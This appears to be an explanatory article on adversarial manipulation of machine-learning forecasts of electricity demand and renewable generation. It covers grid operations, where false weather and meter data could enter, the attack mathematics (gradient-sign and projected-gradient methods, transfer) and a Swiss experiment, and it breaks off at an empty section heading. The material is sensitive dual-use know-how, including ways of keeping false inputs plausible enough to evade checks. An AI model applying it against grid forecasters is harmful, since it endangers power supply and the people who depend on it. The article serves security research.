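# Adversarial manipulation of machine-learning forecasts of electricity demand and of wind and solar generation

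## How electricity forecasts are made, used and exposed to false data

A short-term electricity forecast is an estimate of how much power customers will use, or how much wind turbines and solar panels will produce, over the next few minutes to about a week. Grid operators need these forecasts because supply has to match demand from moment to moment, but a large steam plant may take many hours to start, so the decision about which plants will run tomorrow has to be made today. If the demand forecast is too low, the grid may run short of capacity, and if it is too high, customers pay for plants that weren't needed.

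For decades, research on these forecasts aimed almost entirely at accuracy. Neural networks improved it, but a small, deliberately chosen change to their input can change the output a lot, a weakness computer scientists first explored in spam filters and image classifiers. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, studied the effect of making such changes to the temperatures used in a demand forecast. They say they were the first to evaluate the security of demand forecasting as part of running a power system. Other researchers have since attacked wind, solar and price forecasts in simulation. How much this should worry a grid operator depends a good deal on institutional facts, such as where the weather data comes from and whose forecast sets the schedule.

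### What a forecaster takes in

Demand, which engineers call load, varies with the weather and the calendar. PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, bases its short-term forecast on the season, weekday, hour, holidays, temperature, cloud cover, wind and humidity (PJM, 2020). It also uses recently measured load, the load on similar past days, and a forecast of rooftop solar output, which it sees only as a reduction in demand.

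Temperature affects electricity demand most on hot days, because of air conditioning. In a training presentation, PJM (2023) plotted a year of weekday daytime load against temperature and found slopes from about 400 megawatts (MW) per degree Fahrenheit up to about 2,600 MW per degree in hot weather. Attack studies often let the attacker alter temperature data by a few degrees. On PJM's steepest slope, 4 degrees would correspond to more than 10,000 MW, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. This is a crude upper limit because it assumes the same error in the same direction across the whole region, and because the slope reflects how customers' demand responds to temperature, not how any particular model does.

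Grid operators get their weather data mostly from outside sources. PJM takes a weighted average of three commercial vendors' forecasts and adjusts the weights based on their past accuracy. ISO New England, which serves the six New England states, also combines three private vendors' forecasts, according to its *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use*. It also gets past weather observations from ground stations through a vendor (ISO New England, 2025). ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, uses data from 49 weather stations. In *Board Education*, Woodfin and Billo (2024) told ERCOT's directors that it was using four global weather models and three vendor forecasts, and had contracted for more, which would bring the total to 14.

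Operators then run several demand models side by side, most of them simpler than the deep networks in recent research papers. PJM blends the results of a group of neural networks, some of them tuned for sudden changes in the weather, and a group of algorithms that search for similar past days. Its dispatchers also adjust the forecast by hand throughout their shift. ISO New England has a written procedure for combining a similar-day method with a neural network. The New York operator, NYISO, fits neural networks and linear regressions for each of eleven zones and adds up the zones. ERCOT's in-house models are also neural networks and linear regressions. Its four in-house forecasts all come from the same model and differ only in their weather inputs. One deliberately uses the most extreme weather forecast available for each zone for the day ahead. ERCOT averages the four with two more forecasts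 from its control-room software.

Wind and solar forecasts depend on the weather even more than demand forecasts do, because wind speed and sunlight determine almost all of the output. Forecasters usually start with a global weather model, feed its results into a finer regional one, and add local measurements. The Kuwait Renewable Energy Prediction System, described in slides posted by ESIG, an association of power-system specialists, uses two global models along with data from wind turbines, weather stations and a Meteosat satellite. The last step converts the weather forecast into a power forecast, using either the known characteristics of the equipment or a statistical model fitted to past output. One statistical method in the same slides, the analog ensemble, finds past forecasts that resemble today's and uses what happened on those days as the range of likely outcomes. Converting weather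 to power can magnify errors. At mid-range wind speeds, a turbine's output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a wind forecast that is 10% too high produces a power forecast about 33% too high.

### How operators measure error

The commonest yardstick for demand is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each hour the analyst takes the size of the miss, ignores its sign, divides by the true load, and then averages over all hours:

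MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual

Wind and solar output is often close to zero, so even a small miss can be a very large percentage of the true value. Forecasters of wind and solar therefore tend to use the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss. For wind, they usually express it as a percentage of installed capacity. Squaring gives large misses more weight. If a forecast misses by 100 MW in each of three hours and by 500 MW in a fourth, the average miss is 200 MW but the RMSE is about 265 MW.

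Forecast errors are ordinarily small. PJM's *Load Forecasting Supports Reliability and Efficiency* says forecasters aim to stay within 3% of actual use. ERCOT publishes a monthly MAPE for forecasts made a day, six hours and three hours ahead. It also publishes a "backcast", made by rerunning its current models with the weather that actually occurred. The difference between the forecast and the backcast is roughly the error caused by the weather forecast. Neither MAPE nor RMSE shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. A forecast that is 3% too low every evening scores the same as one that is 3% too low on some evenings and 3% too high on others, but an attacker would much prefer the first.

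### How far operators use machine learning

Machine learning is not new in electricity forecasting, but the industry is adopting newer deep-learning methods slowly. PJM describes its hourly demand forecast, which uses neural networks, as one of its first applications of machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports two forecasting tools in use that include deep learning, one for how much charge the batteries on its system hold and one for the demand of large flexible customers. Each averages seven kinds of regression model, most of them built from decision trees, and adds a long short-term memory network (a neural network designed for sequences) for some extreme weather. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption elsewhere partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

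The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in the central United States, buys demand forecasts from several vendors and must decide how much to rely on each. *LAF-Net* (Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that uses the vendors' past errors to weight their forecasts for each hour of the next day, then adds a small correction. Over 27 days in March 2025, the network had a system-wide mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 1.47%, compared with 2.35% for the better of two vendors. Both vendors had also underestimated demand at the daily peak by an average of about 1,700 to 1,800 MW, and the network removed nearly all of that bias. In a second test, over eight weeks in July and August 2025, its average error across MISO's 38 local areas was about 26% lower than the better vendor's. Both tests used recorded data, and the researchers warn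 that the network may do worse under weather or demand patterns missing from its training data.

Adoption among utilities is more uneven. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that AI already supports demand forecasting, but that uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what inputs an AI system had used or why it acted as it did. This would make it harder to determine later whether an input had been false. Other utilities are only starting to use AI. *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a state-owned utility's plans to use AI tools for weather and load forecasts.

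AI weather models predict the weather from patterns in past weather, whereas traditional numerical models solve the equations of the atmosphere. Traders adopted the AI models quickly. In Energy Connects' *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded*, the head of the Danish trading firm InCommodities credits the European weather centre's AI model with improving the firm's predictions. Suppliers of wind and solar forecasts have been more cautious. *Presenting AI forecasting and solar risk assessment at ESIG 2026* (2026), an announcement by the German company energy & meteo systems, says that AI models often beat numerical ones in benchmarks but that the company still prefers machine learning it can explain. Rohwer (2026), who spoke for the company at the ESIG workshop in June 2026, says in *Using AI for Operational Forecast Production* that the AI models still lack some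 of the variables and the fine resolution that power forecasts need. The company forecasts for about a terawatt of wind and solar capacity and was still evaluating how to use AI weather models.

So an experiment that attacks one deep network fed by one temperature series targets a simpler system than PJM or ERCOT runs. A smaller utility or a trading firm may run something quite close to it, but such companies publish few operating documents.

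### From the forecast to running generators

Most simulations of false forecasts use a two-stage model of the day, which Chen and colleagues set out clearly. The day before, a computer program solves the unit commitment problem by choosing which generators to switch on in each hour to meet the forecast demand at the lowest cost. It has to account for start-up costs, the minimum time each plant must stay on or off, how fast each plant can change its output, and the limits of the power lines. It also has to leave some reserve, which is spare generating capacity held ready to cover forecast errors and failures. On the day itself, economic dispatch divides the actual demand among the running generators at the lowest cost. If those generators cannot meet the demand, the operator disconnects some customers, which is called load shedding.

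In this model, a false forecast changes which power plants are running but not how much electricity customers use. The damage therefore depends on how many plants can still start at short notice and how much reserve the operator already held.

Real operators can also revise their decisions many times between the two stages. MISO makes its day-ahead forecast at 2 p.m., ten hours before the day begins. PJM updates its hourly forecast every hour and looks seven days ahead. It also produces a forecast every five minutes for the next six hours by drawing a smooth curve from recently measured load into the hourly forecast. The dispatch program mainly uses this shorter forecast. As delivery approaches, the forecast therefore depends more on meter readings and less on weather. A false weather forecast should have less effect as the hours pass, while false meter readings would matter most near delivery.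 In the last seconds and minutes, automatic controls hold the grid's frequency steady by raising and lowering the output of some plants, without using any forecast.

### Whose forecast sets the schedule

The two-stage model leaves out the auction. In the organised markets that cover much of the United States, retailers and other buyers bid for the power they expect to need, generators submit offers, and the auction commits plants to satisfy the bids, rather than the operator simply scheduling plants to meet its own demand forecast. PJM's training presentation states that its load forecast "is not used in Day-Ahead Market".

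Under the market manual of PJM (2025), bidding closes at 11:00 on the day before delivery, and PJM posts the resulting schedules and prices by 13:30. Generators may then revise their offers until 14:15. PJM next runs a second commitment, the Reliability Assessment and Commitment, which uses its own updated load forecast to find any additional plants that reliability requires, at the lowest start-up and idling cost. PJM may repeat this step through the evening and during the operating day as the forecast changes. The revision that PJM (2026) put before its members in June 2026 kept the rule that the auction clears on bids.

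The later run adds plants to those the auction has already committed, so an attacker who raises the forecast can lead PJM to start plants it does not need, which costs money. Lowering the forecast leaves the auction's schedule unchanged but weakens the check on it. This causes trouble only if buyers have also bid for too little electricity and no later run catches the shortfall.

Buyers might well bid for too little electricity, because they may be relying on the same information as the grid operator. PJM notes that its members often use its published hourly forecast when they plan their bids. NYISO's *Market Administration and Control Area Services Tariff* (2025) requires customers in New York to submit their own load forecasts as part of the day-ahead process, but those customers may buy weather data from the same vendors as the operator. Corrupting a widely used weather feed could therefore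 distort the operator's forecast and buyers' bids at the same time, whereas corrupting only the operator's model would affect the auction only to the extent that buyers copy the operator's numbers.

PJM makes two smaller exceptions to bid-based clearing. First, it rejects a retailer's bids if they exceed 1.3 times the retailer's recent share of PJM's own peak forecast for the zone (or that share plus 10 MW, if greater). The forecast would have to be about 23% too low before this cap would constrain an honest retailer with a steady share. Second, PJM schedules some plants ahead of the auction when it forecasts a system emergency. D'Antonio (2026), its director of energy market operations, explained to a committee of members that it has done this since Winter Storm Elliott, the cold wave of December 2022. The second exception matters more because it lets PJM's forecasts affect the schedule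 more directly on the most dangerous days.

The auction also determines who pays for forecast errors. PJM runs a two-settlement market, which clears once a day ahead and again in real time, and participants settle any deviation from their day-ahead position at the real-time price. Suppose a retailer buys 1,000 megawatt-hours for some hour at a day-ahead price of $40 each, and its customers then use 1,050. It pays $40,000 for the first 1,000 and buys the other 50 at the real-time price, which adds $4,500 if that price has risen to $90. If its customers use only 950, it sells 50 back at the real-time price. Anyone who could predict the direction of other people's forecast errors could profit from the gap between the two prices, even without owning a power plant, because PJM also accepts purely financial bids and offers in the day-ahead market.

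A vertically integrated utility owns power stations and serves its own customers outside such a market. It has no auction between forecast and schedule, and it decides what to run largely from its own forecast of its load. The two-stage model fits such a utility much better than it fits PJM, which matters when a simulation study refers to "the system operator" in general.

In much of Europe, forecasting is more dispersed. Suppliers, generators and traders are each responsible for keeping their purchases and sales in balance, and they forecast for themselves or pay somebody to do it. Some forecasts are also inputs to other forecasts. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) built a neural network that predicts German day-ahead prices from forecasts of load, solar output, and onshore and offshore wind, together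 with the previous day's prices. They then used its predictions to schedule factories that can shift their electricity use. An error in a wind forecast could therefore change a factory's production schedule even if nobody tampered with the factory's systems.

### Where false data could enter

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to push the output in the direction an attacker wants. The attacker looks for the pattern of small errors that shifts the forecast most, whereas a broken thermometer's errors aren't chosen for their effect. Researchers cap the change to any one input value with a perturbation limit, written epsilon, which stands in for what an operator would notice. An untargeted attack aims for any large error, a targeted attack for a specific false forecast, and a semi-targeted attack for a forecast within a chosen range.

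Attackers can alter a trained model's inputs when it makes a forecast, which is called evasion, or corrupt the historical data used to fit it, which is called poisoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, name three stages at which poisoning could happen: when instruments sample the data, when someone labels it, and when it is stored on a server. Evasion affects only the forecasts made from the altered inputs, whereas poisoning can affect every later forecast until someone repairs the records and refits the model. The term "data integrity attack" covers both.

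Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which way to change each input. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, but Chen and colleagues let theirs know the general type of model and submit a limited number of trial inputs to see how the forecast responds. They justify this by pointing to companies that sell forecasting as a service. Such access is plausible for those services, but it seems less plausible that an outsider could submit trial inputs to a set of in-house models whose output dispatchers then adjust by hand.

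Attack studies tend to target the weather feed because, as Chen and colleagues observe, operators usually keep their models safe but have to take in weather forecasts from external services. How well those services are protected is a separate question. Load readings travel from meters and substations over the operator's communication network, and false readings there could distort both the latest inputs and the historical record. Someone with access inside the organisation could alter the inputs after they arrive, or the stored history. Where one company's forecast is another's input, as in the German price model, the false data may arrive as part of what looks like a legitimate forecast.

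ERCOT's review gives some evidence of how well a large operator notices bad inputs, though none of it concerns an attack. The operator found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous data entering the dispatch program. Its rule-based checks were slow, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to find them faster. The operator also warned that a new model may use data that nobody previously considered sensitive, and that the security of such data may need to be reassessed once it feeds critical operating decisions.

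## Mathematical analysis of why small input changes can move a forecast

An attacker who can falsify some of a forecaster's inputs must choose the false values. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as the reverse of the forecaster's problem. The forecaster adjusts the model's parameters to make its errors small, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the inputs to make the errors large. For a linear model, the attacker's problem has an exact solution, and the standard attacks on neural networks build on that solution.

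### The attacker's problem

Write x for the list of inputs, f(x) for the forecast and δ for the list of changes the attacker makes. An attacker who wants the highest possible forecast solves

maximise f(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

and one who wants the lowest possible forecast minimises the same quantity. Chen and colleagues let only the temperatures vary and hold past load and the calendar fixed.

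The limit on an attacker might apply to the number of inputs changed, the average change or the largest change, depending on what the operator's checks look for. Mathematicians use the term "norm" for such measures of total size. Chen and colleagues cap the largest change, as most studies do.

Pushing a forecast up or down is only one possible aim. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, proposed the division into untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted attacks, because the usual scheme for classifiers did not carry over. A classifier picks the right category or a wrong one, but a forecast can be wrong by any amount. With L for a measure of error such as the mean squared error, and y for the true outcome, the three problems are:

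- Untargeted: maximise L(f(x + δ), y).
- Semi-targeted: maximise the same quantity, subject to a ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ b.
- Targeted: minimise L(f(x + δ), y′), where y′ is the false forecast the attacker wants.

An untargeted attack may produce a forecast so implausible that somebody notices, and the bounds in a semi-targeted attack guard against that. Heinrich and colleagues also call an attack semi-targeted if it pushes the forecast in one chosen direction, as Chen and colleagues' attack does. In a targeted attack, Kortmann and Cramer flipped the predicted daily price curve around its average and tripled its swings, so that expensive hours would look cheap to a factory planning its production.

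The untargeted version depends on the true value y, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. Researchers working with old data can look it up, but this gives their simulated attacker information that a real one would lack. Kortmann and Cramer instead used the model's own forecast plus a little random noise in place of y. Without the noise, the starting error and its slope would both be zero, so the calculation would have no direction in which to begin. An attacker who only wants the forecast higher or lower doesn't need y.

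### A linear example

Suppose a model forecasts demand from the temperatures at 1, 2 and 3 p.m., with weights of +60, −40 and +30 MW per degree. If all three temperatures are 4 degrees too high, the forecast rises by 4 × (60 − 40 + 30) = 200 MW. If an attacker instead raises the first and third by 4 degrees and lowers the second by 4, each temperature is still off by 4 degrees, but the forecast rises by 4 × (60 + 40 + 30) = 520 MW.

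The general rule follows directly. The forecast changes by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on input i. Each product can be at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when the attacker moves the input by the full ε in the direction of the weight's sign. So

largest possible change in the forecast = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) proves that the worst error an attacker can cause is the size of the model's error without the attack plus this largest change. If the forecast in the example was already going to be 100 MW too low, an attacker could make it 620 MW too low by pushing it down, but only 420 MW too high by pushing it up.

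Their result also covers other norms. If the attacker has 4 degrees in total to divide among the three hours, the most effective attack puts them all on the hour with the largest weight, which moves the forecast by 240 MW. If the limit of 4 applies to the square root of the sum of squared changes, the largest possible shift is about 312 MW. A "4-degree attack" on the same model can therefore move the forecast by up to 240, 312 or 520 MW, depending on the norm.

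### More inputs, more room for the attacker

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same sum to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. If each of n inputs can change by at most ε and the average absolute weight is m, the largest change in the output is ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. If the example had 24 hourly temperatures with the same average absolute weight, about 43 MW per degree, the worst pattern of 4-degree changes would move the forecast by about 4,160 MW.

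The effect of random errors grows much more slowly with the number of inputs because the errors partly cancel. If each of the 24 temperatures were 4 degrees too high or too low at random, and the weights were equal in size, the forecast would typically change by about 850 MW. The worst case exceeds the typical random case by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 5 for 24 inputs and 100 for 10,000. A model can therefore be little affected by thermometer noise and still be easy to attack.

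But the average weight usually changes as inputs are added. If a forecaster replaces one temperature, which has a weight of 50, with the average of 24 temperatures, each gets a weight of about 2, and the sum of absolute weights is still 50. Ribeiro and Schön construct a case in which the sum does grow. It has m inputs, each only weakly related to the outcome, and the best weight for each is 1/√m. As m increases, the expected squared error falls towards zero while the sum of weights, √m, grows without limit, so the model becomes both more accurate and more fragile. Ribeiro and Schön stress that the results depend on scaling. Here, each input gets smaller as m grows, while the attacker's limit stays fixed. If the inputs stayed the same size, the model would be an average of m thermometers, with weights that add up to 1. Having many inputs is therefore dangerous mainly when the weights are large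 and of opposite sign, as in the three-hour example.

### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, but at any given input it has a gradient, the list of slopes that give the change in the forecast per unit change in each input. For small changes the network behaves roughly like a linear model with those slopes as its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input by the full ε in the direction of its slope's sign:

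δ = ε × sign(gradient)

For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method gives the exact worst case when each input can change by no more than a fixed amount. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that the method also works on neural networks because designers deliberately keep them close to linear to make them easier to train.

Electricity demand is not very linear in temperature, though. It rises in both hot and cold weather and is fairly flat in between. On a mild day the slope at the true temperature may be close to zero, and a single step based on it can miss the steeper part of the curve a few degrees away. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps. After each step the attacker recalculates the gradient, and any input that has moved more than ε from its true value goes back to the limit. For an untargeted attack, one round is

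new x = clip(old x + α × sign(gradient of L))

where α is the step size and "clip" enforces the limit. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead, because it reduces the distance to the false forecast. Heinrich and colleagues took 100 steps and Kortmann and Cramer took 10. Some versions start from a random point within the limit, but Heinrich and colleagues found that this made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

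Kortmann and Cramer note that the procedure only takes some steps towards solving the attacker's problem. For a neural network, the damage found in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. A failed attack does not show that a model is safe, so some researchers compute certified bounds instead.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

A black-box attacker who can submit trial inputs can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and then lowering each input in turn and comparing the two forecasts, as Chen and colleagues did. Each estimate of the gradient takes two queries per input, so 24 temperatures need 48 queries. The weather maps that Heinrich and colleagues fed to their model of German wind power contain 8,500 grid points for each of five hours, so they would need 85,000 queries.

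An attacker without access to the model can fit a substitute to similar data, use it to work out false inputs, and hope that they also mislead the real model. Researchers call this transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues thought their linear account explained it: models fitted to similar data end up with similar weights, so a pattern of signs that misleads one will tend to mislead another. Five years later, Chen and colleagues still called the theory an open question. In their tests, attacks built on a substitute did somewhat less damage than attacks based on queries. However, they fitted the substitute to the same training data as the real model, which favors the attacker, and they say that different data could weaken the attack.

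Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether attacks transfer between four recent forecasting networks with quite different designs. When they changed past electricity consumption readings by up to 10%, their attack raised the mean squared error by an average of 26% on the model used to design it, but by only 8% on the other three. On road traffic data, a standard gradient-sign attack raised the error of the model it was designed on by 86%, but changed the error of the others by 3% or less, and in one case lowered it. An attacker who knows the general type of model, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, may therefore have a large advantage.

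### Legitimate and excess sensitivity

Warmer weather increases demand on a summer afternoon, so a good model has to raise its forecast when temperatures rise. If customers use 50 MW more for each degree of warming, a model given temperatures that are 4 degrees too high should produce a forecast that is 200 MW too high. This sensitivity is legitimate, and the error comes from the data. A model without it would be unaffected by false temperatures but would be useless for forecasting.

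The other 320 MW in the example is excess sensitivity. It appears only when the 2 p.m. temperature moves opposite to its neighbours, and customers don't respond to such a zigzag by using 520 MW more. The split is less clean in practice, because buildings store heat and the timing of a warm spell matters somewhat. Studies often report a single figure for the error under attack, which combines both parts. The natural comparison is the error caused by a uniform shift of the same size.

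Excess sensitivity can arise even in a model that fits its data perfectly. Suppose that in the historical record the three temperatures always rose and fell together by the same amount. The record would then determine only the sum of the weights, 50 MW per degree. Weights of 60, −40 and 30 would fit it exactly as well as three equal weights of 16.7, and the two models would be equally accurate on similar data. Yet if each temperature can be changed by up to 4 degrees, the worst change moves the first model's forecast by 520 MW and the second's by 200 MW. Real temperatures at neighbouring hours are similar enough that the data only weakly determine how to divide the weight among them.

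Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for neural networks. A network starts training with random weights, and each training step changes them only in directions in which the data vary. In all other directions the random starting weights remain. Melamed and colleagues show that the part of the gradient lying in those unused directions is, with high probability, at least

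√( (k/m) × (ℓ/d) / 2 )

where k/m is the share of the network's hidden units that are active for the given input and ℓ/d is the share of directions in which the training data never vary. If half the units are active and the data leave 90% of the directions unused, the bound is about 0.47, on a scale where an average data value is about 1. The less the inputs vary independently, the larger this leftover gradient becomes. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, reduces it.

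The theorem is about a classifier with one hidden layer and data that lie exactly in a flat subspace, so it applies to a demand forecaster only by analogy. A large gradient also does not guarantee that a small input change will do harm. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a small change will do harm, but under a condition that would require more than 60,000 unused directions for a network with 100 hidden units. A model fed with 24 temperatures has far fewer.

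A network can still have more excess sensitivity than a linear regression on the same inputs. It has many more parameters that the data can leave undetermined, and its gradient changes from one input to the next, so an engineer can't find a weight like the example's −40 by inspecting a single list. Linear models aren't safe either, as the example shows. Goodfellow and colleagues defend deep networks on this point because a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays nearly constant around each training example. Ordinary training doesn't push the network toward such a function.

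Heinrich and colleagues chose a perturbation limit that helps to separate the two kinds of sensitivity. They allowed changes in wind speed of about 0.5 metres per second. On the power curve of a common turbine, such a change should never alter output by more than 10% of its maximum, so a larger change in the forecast is hard to justify physically. Their models for single wind farms, which each used one series of wind speeds, mostly behaved as physics would suggest. To make one of them follow a false forecast closely, the attacker had to change the wind by about 20 times the normal limit, and the falsified wind series often had the same shape as the false forecast. In the model that used weather maps of Germany, however, small increases in some places and decreases in others, all under 0.5 metres per second, changed the forecast by far more than 10%. The researchers suspect that the large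 number of inputs is responsible. That fits the linear analysis, but the two kinds of model also differed in design, data and area covered, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

The distinction may also help explain why attacks transfer so unevenly between models. Accurate models of the same system should share their legitimate sensitivity, because they all have to reproduce the same physical response, but excess sensitivity left over from random starting weights should differ between models. Su and colleagues found something like this when they plotted their false data. The standard attack produced erratic patterns that differed between models, while their own method, which transferred better, produced very similar ones. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly.

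### Why a limit on each value is not enough

A temperature series that is 4 degrees too high at 1 p.m., 4 degrees too low at 2 p.m. and 4 degrees too high at 3 p.m. would look strange to anyone who plotted it, whereas a series that is 4 degrees too high all afternoon might pass for an ordinary forecast error. The per-value limit does not distinguish between them, because it restricts only the size of the change to each value.

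Limiting how much the errors at consecutive hours can differ greatly reduces the worst case. If they can differ by at most D degrees, the attacker does best by raising the first and third temperatures by 4 degrees and the second by 4 − D, which moves the forecast by 200 + 40 × D MW. With D = 1, the worst case is 240 MW instead of 520. The limit removes nearly all the excess over 200 MW, which is the forecast's legitimate response when all three temperatures rise by 4 degrees.

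Su and colleagues point out that most attacks also ignore whether false values agree from one forecast run to the next. A forecaster that runs every hour on the last 96 hours of data uses each reading 96 times. Standard attacks calculate new false values for each run, so the reading for 3 p.m. on Monday might be too high in one run and too low in the next. An attacker would have to rewrite a real database's history every hour to store such data. When the researchers limited the standard attack on the traffic data to one false value per reading, picked at random from the values it had calculated, the increase in squared error fell from 86% to about 4%. Their own method, which looks for the single value that does the most harm across all the runs, raised it to 15%. Many published error figures may therefore overstate what an attacker could do by falsifying recorded readings. This objection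 is weaker for weather forecasts, because a vendor revises its forecast for a given hour several times anyway.

False weather data has to be consistent across locations as well as over time. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on AI weather models, evaluates false weather maps partly by Moran's I, a statistic that is high when nearby points have similar values, and partly by how closely each point's values follow its own earlier ones. An existing attack examined in the study disturbed the spatial pattern and left visible changes far from the targeted region. The study's own method splits the weather data into broad patterns and fine detail and puts the larger changes into the fine detail, which kept both statistics closer to their original values. The attack in *Forecasting Fails* (2025) brought a weather model's forecasts close to the attacker's targets even though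 its changes had to be smooth, confined to one region and limited to a few weather variables. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) likewise reports that false observations altered forecasts of extreme weather while barely changing the statistics of the input.

Stricter plausibility rules weaken attacks but do not rule them out, at least for weather models with very many inputs. These tests of realism are also less strict than the laws of physics. A smooth temperature map with the right correlations can still be inconsistent with the accompanying pressure and wind maps, and a meteorologist might notice.

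Checks that compare neighbouring hours or stations would not catch the simplest falsification, a rise of 4 degrees in every hour and at every station, because it leaves the differences between readings unchanged. This rise moves the example forecast by 200 MW. A model refitted not to respond to it would also not respond to a real heat wave, so the operator would need other evidence, such as an independent weather source, to tell the two apart.

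## Controlled experiments on demand forecasters

Researchers usually measure an attack's effect by training a forecasting model on recorded data, altering some of its inputs, and comparing its errors with and without the alteration. Such an experiment isolates the effect on that one model.

### False temperatures in Switzerland

In 2019, Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of research. They used Switzerland's hourly load data for January 2015 to mid-May 2017 from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. They got day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other cities from Dark Sky, a commercial service. The load was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

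They trained three kinds of neural network on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. A feed-forward network takes all the inputs at once, while a recurrent network takes them hour by hour. The third, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), is a recurrent network that can retain information for longer. All three received past load, temperatures, weather type (such as sunny or rainy), hour, weekday and season. The simulated attacker could change only the temperatures, each by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit. The table gives each network's MAPE.

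| Network | No attack | Attack designed on a substitute model | Attack designed with trial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

False temperatures raised the forecast error to between six and eight times its normal level. On the recurrent network, an attack using trial queries did about as much damage as one using full knowledge of the parameters would have. Pushing the forecast down, which is the more dangerous direction for the grid, generally caused larger percentage errors than pushing it up. Calculating the false temperatures took less than 0.6 seconds per forecast on a laptop.

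Much smaller temperature changes also moved the recurrent network's forecast, by more than 500 MW in some hours with a limit of 1 degree and by more than 1,200 MW with a limit of 5 degrees. Chen and colleagues plotted the original and false temperatures over 300 hours and judged them similar enough to escape an operator's notice. They did not run an automatic check on the false data.

Fitting the substitute to the real model's own training data favors the attacker. The assumption is somewhat realistic here, because anyone could have downloaded the same load data and bought the same weather forecasts. But an outsider wouldn't know which years, cities and input variables a real forecaster had chosen, and a utility's own records may not be public.

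The networks also relied on a single weather source. If an operator instead averaged three vendors' forecasts with equal weights and the attacker controlled one of them, a false increase of 4 degrees in that forecast would raise the average by only 1.3 degrees.

### Comparing the error with real demand

Part of the damage in the Swiss experiment comes from the forecaster's legitimate sensitivity to temperature. Chen and colleagues did not report testing a uniform 4-degree shift in every temperature, which would show how large that part is, or random errors of the same size. Measurements of how real demand responds to temperature allow a rough estimate, though the ones below come from other countries.

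Green Deal Ukraina's *Daily average temperature vs peak electricity demand & CHP generation* shows that in Ukraine in 2019, peak demand was more than 40% higher when the daily average temperature was −10°C than when it was 17°C. Nearly all of the change occurred below 15°C, where demand rose by about 1.6% for each degree the temperature fell. The French engineering school Mines Paris found a similar pattern in French data for 2012, with winter peaks rising roughly in a straight line as the temperature fell and no dependence on temperature above about 15°C.

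If Swiss demand responded to temperature as Ukraine's does, a uniform temperature error of 4°F on a cold day should change the forecast by about 3.6%. The attacks added between 7.5 and 11.4 percentage points to the average error, so demand's real response to temperature would explain roughly a third to a half of the increase. The share could be higher if Swiss demand is more sensitive to cold than Ukraine's, and lower on mild days.

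The 1-degree result is harder to explain by the weather. At Ukraine's rate, 1°F would change a load of 8,000 MW by about 70 MW, but some forecasts moved by more than 500 MW. A real change in demand that large seems implausible, because the Swiss load normally varied by only about 3,000 MW across day and night and all seasons. At 500 MW per degree, a change of six degrees would cover that whole range. Most of the movement in those hours must have come from the forecasts' excess sensitivity to temperature.

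That is partly encouraging, because better training could in principle remove the excess sensitivity without making the model less useful. It also means the size of the Swiss errors may reflect these three networks more than demand forecasting in general. Chen and colleagues repeated some runs with different random starting weights, but used only one country and one set of inputs.

Later researchers have mostly used the same kind of attack. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks* (2025) studies the order in which a local network reconnects customers after an outage. It simulates an attacker who also changes only the weather data, on the grounds that most earlier attacks did so and that weather data are more exposed than other inputs.

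### Withheld data

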